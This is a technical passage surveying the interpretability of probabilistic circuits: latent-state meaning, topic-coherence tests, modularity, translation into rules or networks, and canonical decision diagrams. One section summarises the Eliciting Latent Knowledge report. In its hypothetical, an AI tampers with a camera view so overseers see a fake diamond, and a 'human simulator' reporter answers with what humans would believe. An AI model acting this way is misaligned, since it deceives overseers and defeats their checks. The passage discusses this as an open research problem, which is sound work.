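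Liu and colleagues used one latent variable for each patch rather than one for each sum node, because they judged that the meaning of a sum node's variable depends too heavily on the circuit's structure and weights for a teacher to supervise it. As evidence that the states are meaningful, they show sample patches from four randomly chosen clusters, and the patches within a cluster look alike. The clusters are still identified only by number, and later training can change what they represent. *Understanding the Distillation Process from Deep Generative Models to Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2023) reports that the finished circuit can outperform its teacher, so it doesn't just copy the teacher's model.

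The advantage in fit may have come mostly from a better start to training. Shao and Liu compared distillation with other starting points, using a newer training rule and a different teacher. Of 19 starting points for a 64-state circuit, the teacher's clusters gave the best fit after two epochs, but by the end of training their fit was 5.87 nats per image worse than the best. One simple recipe of random noise did better than the teacher's clusters at five of the seven circuit sizes tested.

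With 64 states on the same tree, circuits that started from equal weights, random noise and the teacher's clusters all finished within about half a nat of each other, at around −2,586 nats per image. We can't tell from these likelihoods whether the circuit that started from the teacher's clusters has more meaningful states, and Shao and Liu didn't compare what the finished states stood for.

### Asking people to read the components

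Researchers have directly tested the link between fit and readability for topic models, which are closely related to circuits. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic is a probability distribution over words. People usually interpret a topic by reading its most probable words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) asked whether those words make sense together.

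In the main test, people saw the five most probable words of a topic plus an intruder that was improbable in that topic but common in another. If the topic is coherent, the intruder should be easy to spot. The top five words of one topic from *New York Times* articles were "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting", and people found the intruder easily. Another topic's top five were four political words and "taxis", and seven of the eight judges picked "taxis" instead of the real intruder. In a second test, people saw the start of a document and four topics, one of which the model gave a low probability for that document, and were asked which topic didn't belong.

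Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to newspaper and Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. On average, people found the intruding word roughly 65 to 80 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for guessing, so many topics were readable. But the kind of model that generally predicted unseen documents best did worst on both human tests. Models with more topics also tended to predict better, but people found their topics less coherent. Choosing a model by its likelihood can therefore mean choosing the less readable one. The differences in fit were small, though, often about 1 per cent in the probability of a typical word, so the result doesn't imply that a badly fitting model would be easier to read.

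The same test would suit circuits. An auditor could draw five records from one component and one from another, then ask a specialist to find the odd one out. Sampling from a component is easy, so most of the time would go to the specialist's judgments. In a circuit with thousands of sum nodes, the auditor could test only a small share. A component deep in the circuit also covers only part of each record, which may be too little for anyone to recognise.

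### A machine's variables and a person's

Even if a component is coherent, the auditor has to work out which human concept it matches. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, focuses on a larger version of this problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan, then carrying out a plan whose predicted picture looks good to people. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake would look fine on camera. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some sense represent the swap, so the researchers want to train a "reporter" that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

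As a test case, they suppose that the system reasons with one Bayesian network and people reason with another. The system's network might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a person's has one for where the diamond is. A good reporter, the "direct translator", computes the person's variable from the system's. A bad one, the "human simulator", works out what a person would believe after watching the video. People can label only the cases they understand, and both reporters give the same answers on those cases, so the training data can't favour the good one. In the worst case, which they call ontology mismatch, the best network for prediction has no variable for familiar things like diamonds.

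A probabilistic circuit makes part of this easier. An auditor can compute the exact probability of any latent state given any evidence, whereas reading the internal state of a neural network is a research problem in itself. The auditor still has to translate that state into human terms. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the system predicts that tampering will produce a misleading picture, its probabilities must reflect the tampering somewhere, but this doesn't identify which latent state to read. All four hiring circuits represent the same dependence between G and H, but in one of them Z is just the applicant's group, so a reporter trained to read "qualified" from that Z would report the group instead.

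Christiano and colleagues chose Bayesian networks for simplicity and expect real systems to be messier. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. It paid out $274,000, but most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, according to its *ELK prize results*.

When people can judge the concept themselves, the designer of a circuit has a more direct remedy. If assessors rate some of the applicants independently, the designer can add the rating as an ordinary observed variable, which the circuit sums out wherever it is missing. The auditor can then query the rating by name and ignore Z. This works only if the assessors are right about the applicants they rate and those applicants are similar enough to the rest.

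## Does splitting variables into separate groups make a circuit modular?

Even if the sum nodes have no recognisable meaning, the product nodes might help a reader. Each product node divides its variables into non-overlapping groups, so a circuit over patient records could have one part for blood tests and another for lifestyle. If those parts were modules, an auditor could study them one at a time.

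Béna and Goodman (2025) distinguish two meanings of "modular" in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. A network is structurally modular if its parts have many connections inside them and few between them. It is functionally modular if each part does a distinct job. Readers need the functional kind. *NeurCAM* (2024) uses Murdoch and colleagues' definition, under which a model is modular if a user can interpret a meaningful portion of it independently of the rest. Lipton uses "decomposability" for a similar idea, that every part of a model has an intuitive explanation. The circuit property of the same name doesn't guarantee such explanations.

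### What a local change leaves alone

Decomposability limits the effects of some changes. If a node's scope is a set of variables $S$, replacing that node everywhere in the circuit with another normalised sub-circuit over $S$ does not change any marginal over variables outside $S$.

To prove this, write $y$ for the values of the variables in $S$ and $z$ for the values of the others. No product node multiplies $n$ by anything that depends on $S$, so the circuit's output has the form

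$$p(y,z)=n(y)\,r(z)+t(y,z),$$

where neither $r$ nor $t$ involves $n$. Summing over $y$ gives

$$p(z)=r(z)\sum_y n(y)+\sum_y t(y,z)=r(z)+\sum_y t(y,z).$$

The replacement $n'$ also sums to 1, so it gives the same result. Conditional probabilities are ratios of marginals, so they also stay the same if the queried and observed variables are all outside $S$.

The change to everything else is also limited. The values of $r(z)$ add up to the probability that a random sample from the circuit passes through $n$. If only one sample in a thousand does, the replacement can change the probability of any event by at most 0.001.

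If a hospital replaces the sub-circuit for blood tests, every earlier audit result that involved only lifestyle variables still holds. An ordinary neural network has no such guarantee, because changing one weight can affect any output. But the guarantee covers only edits confined to one part of the circuit, and retraining normally changes weights everywhere.

### Where containment stops

The guarantee fails when the evidence is inside the scope. In the original hiring circuit, the first component's input node for H has a hiring rate of 0.8. We can replace it with one that has a rate of 0.2 and leave every node over G as it was.

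| Query | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $P(G=1)$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $P(H=1)$ | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| $P(G=1\mid H=1)$ | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Hiring gap | 0.288 | 0 |

Before the change, learning that an applicant was hired raised the first component's weight from 0.6 to 0.86, and G=1 is common in that component. After the change, both components have the same hiring rate, so learning that an applicant was hired doesn't change the probability of G=1.

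The gap therefore comes from how the root mixes its two components, not from the nodes over G or the nodes over H. A reader can compare two components by eye, but in a large circuit the dependence between groups of variables may be spread across thousands of mixture states, which may not mean anything individually.

Neuroscientists test for modules by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares a second, while damage to another region does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) calls this the gold standard. The hiring circuit passes the test for "how common is G=1?" and "how common are hires?", because damage to the nodes over one variable can't affect the marginal of the other. It would pass with any weights, so passing isn't evidence about what the circuit learned. An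 auditor cares about the difference in how the two groups fare, and no part of the circuit computes that alone. Deleting either component of the root removes the gap, but it also changes the shares of G=1 and of hires.

### Few connections, but no separate jobs

Some circuits are very modular in the structural sense. For example, in a tensorized circuit over 200 variables, with blocks of 40 nodes and a vtree that splits the variables in half at the top, each half has about 6.7 million internal edges and only 1,600 edges leading out.

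However, those 1,600 edges come from 40 nodes, and each node is a child of 40 different products. Each product feeds 40 sum nodes. A node that describes one pattern of blood results is therefore paired with 40 different lifestyle patterns and contributes to 1,600 weighted terms. A reader can't tell what the node contributes to the whole without looking at all of those terms.

Without a shared vtree, the groups vary across the circuit. A RAT-SPN with ten copies splits the variables at random in each copy. Two variables have about a one in a thousand chance of falling in the same half every time, so no single part of the circuit handles the blood tests. Using one vtree throughout avoids this but limits what a circuit of manageable size can express.

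Béna and Goodman tested whether giving the parts of a small neural network separate inputs makes them do separate jobs. Each network had two modules of 25 neurons, and each module saw its own handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on the digits and on whether both were odd or both even, so in principle the modules needed to share only one bit. Even with one in nine of the possible connections between them, the modules specialised only weakly. They specialised strongly only when almost no connections remained. Specialisation also weakened when the two digits tended to be the same, because each module's input then contained much information about the other's.

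A circuit separates its inputs more strictly, since nothing passes directly between the two sides of a product. But training still fits both sides to the same mixture states, and groups of variables in real data are usually correlated.

### Neural networks trained to be modular

Researchers first looked for modules in networks that had not been trained to be modular. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph and used an algorithm to divide its neurons into 12 clusters with as little connection between them as possible. Their measure, divided by 12, is roughly the share of connection weight that leads out of a cluster, which would be about 92 per cent if connections were unrelated to the clusters. They also shuffled each layer's weights to test whether the clustering depended on the learned arrangement or only on the mix of large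 and small weights.

The table shows their results for small networks that recognise digits. Some were trained with a penalty that encourages clusters, some were pruned, which deletes most of the weights, and some got both treatments.

| Training | Weight leaving its cluster | Same, after shuffling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 84% | 95.7% |
| Penalty | 74% | 68% | 95.9% |
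| Pruning | 59% | 62% | 93.4% |
| Both | 46% | 53% | 89.6% |

With the penalty alone, the trained networks were less clustered than their own shuffled versions, so the improvement came from the weights' values rather than their arrangement. With both methods, the arrangement did help, but accuracy fell by six points and nearly half the weight still crossed between clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) had already described trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

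Later methods produced much cleaner separation. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave each neuron a position in space and penalised long connections more than short ones, which revealed recognisable structure on many simple tasks. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained networks directly to keep weight inside fixed clusters. They could make every part of a small transformer fully clustered while it still solved modular addition.

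The reward didn't make the clusters more specialised. In an image classifier, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but networks trained without the reward had clusters like that too. In a language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised by topic with or without the reward. The one benefit was that the clustered model needed a smaller subnetwork to recognise each class of image. The unclustered model's subnetworks had 61 per cent more parameters on average.

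In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) tried to make modules specialise by having them compete. The researchers divided a layer into four modules and let only the most active one respond to each image. Training rewarded clear choices and even use of the modules, but didn't assign classes to them. Knowing which module was most active gave 0.649 nats of information about the image's class, out of a possible 1.39. The figure was 0.036 for an ordinary network and 0.049 for one with clustered weights. Accuracy was 57.8 per cent, against 58.8 for the ordinary network.

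Deleting modules gave a weaker result. In one layer, removing a module lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that used it most and by 11.4 points on the others, a difference of 11.0 points that barely exceeds the ordinary network's 10.6. In the next layer the difference was clearly larger than the ordinary network's, at 18.2 points compared with 6.8. A module's activity can therefore predict the class well even when the module isn't much more necessary for that class than for others.

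A module may also be a set of directions in a network's activity, each combining many neurons, rather than a group of neurons. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on several tasks, including two that share no computation, and scored how cleanly they could damage one of these two tasks without damaging the other. In one type of network, the score was 0.00 when they deleted selected neurons and 0.37 to 0.47 when they deleted directions instead. Networks with specialised neurons scored 0.59 to 0.73. Anyone looking for functional modules in a tensorized circuit might face the same difficulty, because nodes in a block can be blended with each other without changing any of the circuit's answers.

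### What sparse networks made readable

The clearest success so far came from removing connections. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest subnetwork that could do it. They call these subnetworks "circuits", but they are unrelated to probabilistic circuits. The subnetworks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

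One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The subnetwork for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects that a quotation mark is present and another detects which kind. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string.

A second subnetwork tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to miss a closing bracket. The full model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers found the weakness by understanding how the subnetwork worked, so they didn't have to guess which inputs to test. An auditor who can only query a probabilistic circuit has no comparable way to find out which queries would expose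 a weakness.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Each subnetwork took a researcher about a day to explain, even though the team had picked tasks that looked simple. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but found evidence that the extracted subnetworks don't match what the full model computes.

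In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights without choosing tasks. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". They counted a weight as explained only if its rule also held on new text.

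| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code (from Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helped, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule. The rules could refer only to nearby words, so some of the unexplained weights may have roles that could be described in other terms. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

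The first step of this method is much easier in a probabilistic circuit. Deleting an edge below a sum node lowers a record's probability, before rescaling, by exactly the fraction given by that edge's flow. For a hired applicant with G=1, the flow to the hiring circuit's first component is 0.955, so deleting that component lowers the output by 95.5 per cent, from 0.352 to 0.016. The two passes used in training compute the flow for every weight at once, whereas the transformer has to run again for each deleted weight. An auditor could therefore list the records for which each weight matters most. Finding a short description that fits the list would be hard, especially where thousands of overlapping states each account for a small share of the same records.

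## Can a learned circuit be turned into something a person can read?

If nobody can read a large circuit directly, a program might translate it into something people can read, such as pictures, a Bayesian network, a list of rules or a written report. A translation is useful to an auditor only if it closely matches what the circuit computes. Someone also has to check that people understand it, which researchers have rarely done.

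### Pictures of single nodes

In a circuit trained on images, each node's scope is a set of pixels, so a program can draw it. In *Visualizing and understanding Sum-Product Networks*, Vergari, Di Mauro and Esposito (2016) drew nodes from circuits learned from small black-and-white images, such as handwritten digits and silhouettes. For each node, they used max-product to look for the most probable setting of the pixels in its scope, and they coloured every other pixel red. Nodes with two or three pixels appeared as blobs, medium-sized nodes as pieces of an outline, and the largest as whole shapes. The learning algorithm, a variant of LearnSPN, had no information about which pixels were adjacent, yet many scopes formed recognisable patches, so the product nodes reflected real structure in the images.

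A picture of this kind shows only the most probable case in a node's distribution. In the original hiring circuit, that case is "G=1, hired" for the first component and "G=0, not hired" for the second. These cases make up only 56 per cent of the first component and 64 per cent of the second, but someone who saw nothing else might conclude that the employer hires one group and rejects the other.

Vergari and colleagues tested the nodes by feeding their values to a simple linear classifier. It recognised digits with about 97.6 per cent accuracy, against 90.6 per cent from the raw pixels. On a harder task, telling convex shapes from others, it reached 84.7 per cent with the node values and 53.5 per cent with the pixels. The nodes carry useful information, but a classifier can use features that no person could name, and the nodes were not tested for whether people could name them.

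Circuits also learn some patterns that don't match human categories. In *Learning and Exploiting Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models*, Vergari grouped digit images for which a circuit makes the same choices at its sum nodes. Images in a group share a slant and a style of stroke, even when they show different digits. What a picture of a node shows also depends partly on the learning algorithm. In *Visualizing Generative Sum-Product Networks on Image Reconstruction*, Geh coloured nodes by scope and found that two structure-learning algorithms led circuits to treat the data very differently.

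### Back to a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network shows which variables depend directly on which, so converting a circuit into one might make its assumptions visible again. Two early methods gave every sum node its own latent variable, so a circuit with 10,000 sum nodes becomes a network with 10,000 unnamed latent variables. In *On the Relationship between Sum-Product Networks and Bayesian Networks*, Zhao, Melibari and Poupart (2015) produce a two-layer network in which latent variables point to observed ones, and they keep it compact by replacing the usual probability tables with decision diagrams. The twin-node construction of Peharz and colleagues produces a network with arrows among the latent variables.

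Butz and colleagues reduce that number with an algorithm called SPN2BN. It counts the sum nodes on the longest path from the root to each sum node, then groups nodes with the same count and the same scope into one latent variable. It draws an arrow from one latent variable to another only if the choice at the first affects which of the second variable's nodes the circuit reaches.

The main example for SPN2BN is a hidden Markov model with three hidden variables. Compiling the model and summing out the hidden variables gives a circuit with five sum nodes. Both older methods turn these nodes into five latent variables, and the arrows they draw obscure the chain. SPN2BN recovers the original chain of three hidden variables, but without their labels.

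This works because the circuit came from a Bayesian network. SPN2BN assumes that someone compiled the circuit by eliminating variables, children before parents, and perhaps summed some of them out. Even when that is true, the output can contain extra arrows. Whenever two variables point to the same third variable, compiling the network and converting it back adds an arrow between them, and this repeats until nothing changes. A network with the arrows A→B→E and C→D→E gains B→D and B→C. The larger network can still represent the same distribution, but a reader can no longer see that B and D were independent.

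Butz and colleagues prove these results and illustrate them on small examples, but they don't test learned circuits or whether people can read the output. A learned circuit usually has no original network to recover. In a tensorized circuit, all the sum nodes in a block have the same scope, so SPN2BN would merge each block into one latent variable. The resulting network would have the shape of the vtree, which the designer chose before training, so its arrows would show nothing the circuit learned. The largest text circuits are already hidden Markov models. Their Bayesian network is a simple chain, but each hidden variable has half a million unnamed states.

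Desana and Schnörr (2019), in *Sum–product graphical models*, avoid the conversion by designing a model that combines the meaning of a graphical model with the speed of a circuit.

### A rule for the likely cases

For some purposes, a reader only needs to know which cases the circuit gives a high probability. *Deriving Comprehensible Theories from Probabilistic Circuits* (Bocklandt, Meert and colleagues, 2024) presents PUTPUT, a method that extracts a logical rule for those cases. Replacing sums with OR and products with AND isn't enough, because the resulting formula is true of every case with a positive probability, and in a trained circuit that is usually every case.

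PUTPUT therefore prunes the circuit first. A threshold determines which records count as likely. The program deletes edges that carry little flow, and chooses how many to delete by comparing the formula with the likely records. It then tries removing each input node in turn, and keeps the removal if the match gets no worse. It measures the match with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of records satisfying the formula that are likely) with recall (the share of likely records that satisfy it).

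To score readability, Bocklandt and colleagues write the rule as a list of clauses that must all hold. If clause $c$ allows $k_X$ of the $n_X$ possible values of variable $X$, its cost in bits is

$$\Upsilon(c)=-\sum_X\frac{k_X}{n_X}\log_2\frac{k_X}{n_X},$$

where the sum covers the variables in the clause. With 32 music styles, a clause that allows only metal costs 0.16, and one that allows 16 of the styles costs 0.5. The "incomprehensibility" of the whole rule adds up, for each clause, its own cost and the costs of all the clauses that share a variable with it. The idea is that someone reading one clause has to keep the related ones in mind.

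Bocklandt and colleagues first tried PUTPUT on circuits each trained on 25 images of a digit. After the edge pruning, the rules had an average incomprehensibility of 2,650, and removing input nodes reduced this to 55. The F1 score stayed at about 0.77. On average, about a quarter of the images that satisfied a final rule were unlikely under the circuit, and the rule missed about a fifth of the likely ones.

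One rule for zeros uses only seven of the 784 pixels. Three must each have a particular colour. The other four form two pairs, and at least one pixel in each pair must match. The rule's incomprehensibility is 3.5, far below the average. But few readers would guess from the rule that it describes a zero, and an image of a four also satisfies it. The formula measures how much a reader has to remember, not whether the rule means anything to them.

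Rules about songs are easier to understand because the variables have names. At a music streaming company, experts define playlists as database queries and check them for mistakes, since one wrong song could spoil the mood in a funeral home. The test used a collection of 360,000 annotated songs. PUTPUT was given a tenth of the songs that matched a known query and was used to generate a query meant to recover all the matching songs. The table compares PUTPUT with whichever of four decision-tree methods had the best F1 score.

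| Playlist | PUTPUT: F1, precision, incomprehensibility | Best rival: F1, precision, incomprehensibility |
|---|---|---|
| One concept, such as rock | 0.73, 0.89, 71 | 0.70, 0.61, 83 |
| Either of two concepts | 0.73, 0.82, 380 | 0.77, 0.99, 135 |
| One of two concepts but not both | 0.66, 0.75, 99 | 0.60, 0.47, 82 |

The F1 scores vary so much between playlists that these gaps mean little. PUTPUT always produces a single query, whereas the other methods averaged between 2 and 16. Some of those methods had a precision of 0.99 on single concepts, which matters to a company that wants no wrong songs. The F1 scores measure how well each query matches the real playlist, not how closely the query follows the circuit. As with the digits, the readability scores came from a formula rather than from music experts.

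### Trees of independences and written reports

LearnSPN creates a product node when some variables look independent within a group of records. In *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models*, Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2022) turn each product node into a statement of this context-specific independence, such as "among women without gestational diabetes, body mass index is independent of age". Their program, ExSPN, arranges the statements in a tree whose branches are labelled with conditions on observed variables.

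To find a label, the program assigns each record to one child of each sum node it reaches. It then trains a small decision tree to predict the assignments and uses the tree's most important features as the label. This replaces a hidden component with a description based on observed variables, which can change the statement's meaning.

In the original hiring circuit, for example, if the program assigns each applicant to the more probable component, the second component receives the applicants with G=0 who weren't hired, and the first receives everyone else. G and H are independent within the first component, so the resulting statement would be that they are independent among applicants who have G=1 or were hired. But under the circuit's distribution, they are strongly dependent in that group, because everyone in it with G=0 was hired, by definition, while only 70 per cent of those with G=1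 were. Karanam and colleagues avoided this assignment step in their main experiments by using LearnSPN's own clusters, but an auditor who receives only a finished circuit would need it.

The full tree has one statement per product node, which is too many to read except in the smallest circuits. A circuit for the Plants data gave 342 statements, averaging nearly ten conditions each. ExSPN shortens the list by keeping only statements that cover enough records and whose labels fit well, with a precision and recall of at least 0.7. That left 23 statements for Plants, and 4 of 194 for a data set about abalone. This filtering removes the statements that are hardest to describe, although they may matter just as much to the circuit's answers.

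Karanam and colleagues also learned circuits from data generated by three known Bayesian networks. Between 83 and 88 per cent of the independence statements matched the true independences for at least 80 per cent of the records they applied to. For an eight-variable study of first pregnancies, a clinician confirmed the independences at the top of the tree. He was one of the paper's authors, so his approval is weak evidence that other clinicians would understand the tree or agree with it.

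*DeepNotebooks* (Völcker, Molina and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that learns a circuit from a table of data and produces an interactive report with charts, text and code. The first part of the report describes the variables and the links between them. The second describes the clusters that the sum nodes form, including how much each variable differs between clusters. The third covers how each variable affects predictions of the others. The system fills in template sentences, such as "There is a strong positive dependency between" two named features.

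Most of the report consists of queries the program chose in advance, so many of its numbers are exact for the model. Its weak point is the choice of what to include, because it normally shows only the five strongest results or those above a threshold. It measures the strength of a link between two categorical variables by normalised mutual information, on a scale from 0 to 1. The hiring gap of 28.8 percentage points scores only 0.06, so a reader relying on the default report could easily miss it, though the document lets them ask for it.

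### A small circuit with named variables

A designer can also avoid the need for translation by keeping the circuit small and giving all its variables names. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, do this for image classification. People first label images with attributes, such as the colour, shape, symbol and text of a traffic sign. A neural network learns to predict these attributes from the image $x$, and a circuit models how they relate to the class $y$:

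$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{a}P_{\text{circuit}}(y\mid a)\prod_kP_{\text{network}}(a_k\mid x).$$

The sum runs over all combinations $a$ of attribute values. The circuit can come from LearnSPN, or a person can write it as a list of rules, with one product node per rule, weighted by the rule's frequency. One rule might be that a red circle with a slash means "no entry". A circuit written as rules is about as readable as a circuit can be.

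The table shows the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

| Task | Ordinary neural network | With a learned circuit | With a circuit of written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two handwritten digits | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Traffic signs | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Celebrity faces, 127 classes | 37.0 | 33.7 | 31.7 |
| Animals, 50 classes | 93.4 | 87.3 | 68.5 |

When a few attributes determine the class, the readable models lose no performance. On animals, performance drops by 6 points with the learned circuit and by 25 with the written rules.

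The circuit explains only the step from attributes to class. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attribute network is still a black box, which might output "red" because of something in the background. Their final stage of training may add to this problem, because it adjusts the network and the circuit together to predict the class correctly. On animals, this stage raised accuracy from 23 to 69 per cent with the written rules. Part of that gain could come from the network using the attribute probabilities to encode the class directly, which would make the attribute names misleading. For each correct prediction, Chen and colleagues also checked whether the attributes that contributed most matched the human labels. They nearly always did, except on animals with the written rules, which the researchers attribute to the rules being too simple for the task. The researchers didn't test whether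 people found the explanations useful.

Named attributes also let an expert correct the model by overwriting an attribute that the network predicts incorrectly. In the ordinary version, this leaves the predictions for the other attributes unchanged. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, compile the circuit from a causal diagram so that a correction also affects whatever the attribute influences. To compute the effect of setting an attribute, the program replaces every entry in that attribute's table with 1, which removes the influence of its causes, and then runs the circuit as usual. The exact answer for a particular image would also require a model of how the image relates to the attributes, so the program approximates it by combining the circuit's result with the network's.

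On ordinary test images, this model did about as well as five others. On images the researchers had distorted or attacked, it made much better use of corrections than the others did, though the corrections came from the true labels rather than from experts. A reader can study the causal diagram without following the circuit's arithmetic. But somebody has to supply the diagram, and it must have no hidden common causes. The compiled circuit can also be exponentially large in the worst case.

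### Size, and checking a translation

The largest trained circuits have about 760 million weights. The methods in the table have worked on far smaller ones.

| Method | Largest circuit reported | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of nodes (Vergari and colleagues) | 198,573 edges | A linear classifier |
| SPN2BN (Butz and colleagues) | Small worked examples | Proofs |
| PUTPUT on digits (Bocklandt and colleagues) | Average size of 4,542 | F1 score and a readability formula |
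| Trees of independences (Karanam and colleagues) | 342 product nodes | Known networks and one co-author |
| Named attributes (Chen and colleagues) | Five attributes and a class | Accuracy and human labels |

A program could draw the nodes of a much larger circuit, but people wouldn't have time to look at them all. The biggest circuit in the first row has 9,428 nodes that cover more than three pixels, and viewing each for ten seconds would take 26 hours. The published pictures show nine random nodes from each of three size ranges.

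PUTPUT reduced its digit circuits to about 9 per cent of their original size. The same reduction would leave a circuit of 760 million weights with about 65 million. ExSPN has a more basic problem with large circuits, because it copies each shared part for every place that uses it. In a tensorized circuit with blocks of 40 nodes, each layer multiplies the number of copies by 1,600, so three layers produce about four billion copies.

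Exact inference helps an auditor check a translation that is short enough. To check a statement that two variables are independent in some context, the auditor can use a few passes to compute the circuit's probabilities for both variables in that context. This would immediately expose the false statement about the hiring data. For the seven-pixel rule, four passes give the exact probability that an image drawn from the circuit satisfies it. Each either-or clause equals 1 minus a product of single-pixel conditions, and multiplying out two such clauses gives four terms. A rule with 30 such clauses would need about a billion passes, so the auditor would have to estimate the probability by sampling.

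## Can two circuits be checked for equality?

An auditor who can't read a circuit may still need to know whether it is the same model as one already tested. A company might get one circuit approved and then deploy another, which its engineers describe as a faster version of the first. A byte-by-byte comparison can show that the models are the same only if the files are identical. Pruning a circuit, rebuilding it for a different vtree or recompiling it with newer software can change the graph without changing the distribution.

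The same check is useful after an edit. If engineers say they replaced only the part for blood tests, the auditor can sum the blood-test variables out of the old and new circuits and check whether the results are equal. There are usually far too many complete cases to compare the circuits on each one.

### One graph per function

Knowledge compilation translates a formula or model once into a circuit on which chosen queries are fast. Some kinds of circuit are canonical, meaning each function has exactly one circuit of that kind once an ordering or vtree is fixed. To check whether two functions are equal, a program compiles both and compares the circuits. Researchers developed this approach for logical functions, whose output is yes or no.

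The best-known canonical form is the ordered binary decision diagram, which Randal Bryant introduced in 1986. Each node tests one variable and has two outgoing edges, one for 0 and one for 1. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends at "yes" or "no".

Suppose an employer interviews applicants who passed a test (T), or who have both a degree (D) and experience (E). With the order D, E, T, the full tree has seven nodes: one for D, two for E and four for T. Two rules shrink it:

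- If both edges of a node lead to the same place, delete the node.
- If two nodes test the same variable and have the same two destinations, merge them.

Applicants with a degree and experience get an interview whatever their test result, so the first rule deletes their T node. The other three T nodes are identical and merge into one. Both edges of the E node for applicants without a degree now lead to that T node, so the first rule deletes this E node too, which leaves three nodes. Another employer might write the policy as "a degree or a pass, and experience or a pass". This is logically the same policy, and it reduces to the same three nodes.

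Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *A canonical generalization of OBDD* that the reduced diagram is also the smallest one for its order. But the order matters as much for a diagram as the vtree does for a circuit. A diagram that checks whether two 50-bit strings are equal needs 150 nodes if it reads the bits in matching pairs, and more than $10^{15}$ if it reads one whole string first. To compare two diagrams with different orders, an auditor must first rebuild one in the other's order, and the result may be too large to store.

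### Deciding on several variables at once

A sentential decision diagram (SDD) follows a vtree instead of a variable order. At each branching point, it divides the possible values of the left-hand variables into cases that don't overlap and that cover all of them. Each case leads to a function of the right-hand variables.

*On the Role of Canonicity in Bottom-up Knowledge Compilation* (Van den Broeck and Darwiche, 2014) gives the example "A and B, or B and C, or C and D", with A and B on the left of the vtree and C and D on the right.

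| Case for A and B | What must still hold |
|---|---|
| Both true | Nothing |
| B true, A false | C |
| B false | C and D |

Someone could also split the last case in two, one for A true and one for A false, but both would require "C and D". A rule called compression merges such cases, and another called trimming removes decisions that make no difference. After both rules are applied, each function has exactly one SDD for a given vtree. The software stores each distinct node only once, so to test whether two functions are equal, it only needs to check whether they point to the same node. If every branching point in the vtree has a single variable on its left, the SDD is an ordinary decision diagram.

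SDDs can be exponentially smaller than decision diagrams. Bova (2016), in *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*, uses a function that counts the 1s among its $n$ inputs and returns the input at that position. For the inputs 1, 0, 1 the count is 2, so it returns the second input, 0. Decision diagrams for this function have exponential size in every variable order. An SDD can split the inputs into $2n$ cases, such as "exactly five 1s, and the fifth input is 1". Each case has a small diagram, so the total size is at most proportional to $n^3$. This SDD isn't compressed, because every case leads straight to yes or no, and compression would merge the cases that share an answer. Bova therefore modifies the function so that its compressed SDD is also small.

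Compression can also make an SDD exponentially larger. Van den Broeck and Darwiche describe a function that finds the first 1 in one list of $n$ bits and returns the bit at the same position in a second list. For a suitable vtree, this function has an SDD of size proportional to $n^2$, but its canonical SDD has size at least proportional to $2^n$. Combining two canonical SDDs, or fixing one variable in a canonical SDD, can cause the same growth.

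In practice, keeping SDDs canonical usually makes them smaller. On 30 standard benchmarks with a fixed vtree, Van den Broeck and Darwiche found that canonical SDDs were often hundreds or thousands of times smaller than non-canonical ones. In one case the size was 890 instead of 9.2 million. Without canonicity, the compiler failed on ten benchmarks. They explain that a compiler with canonical SDDs can detect when it has already combined two functions and reuse the result.

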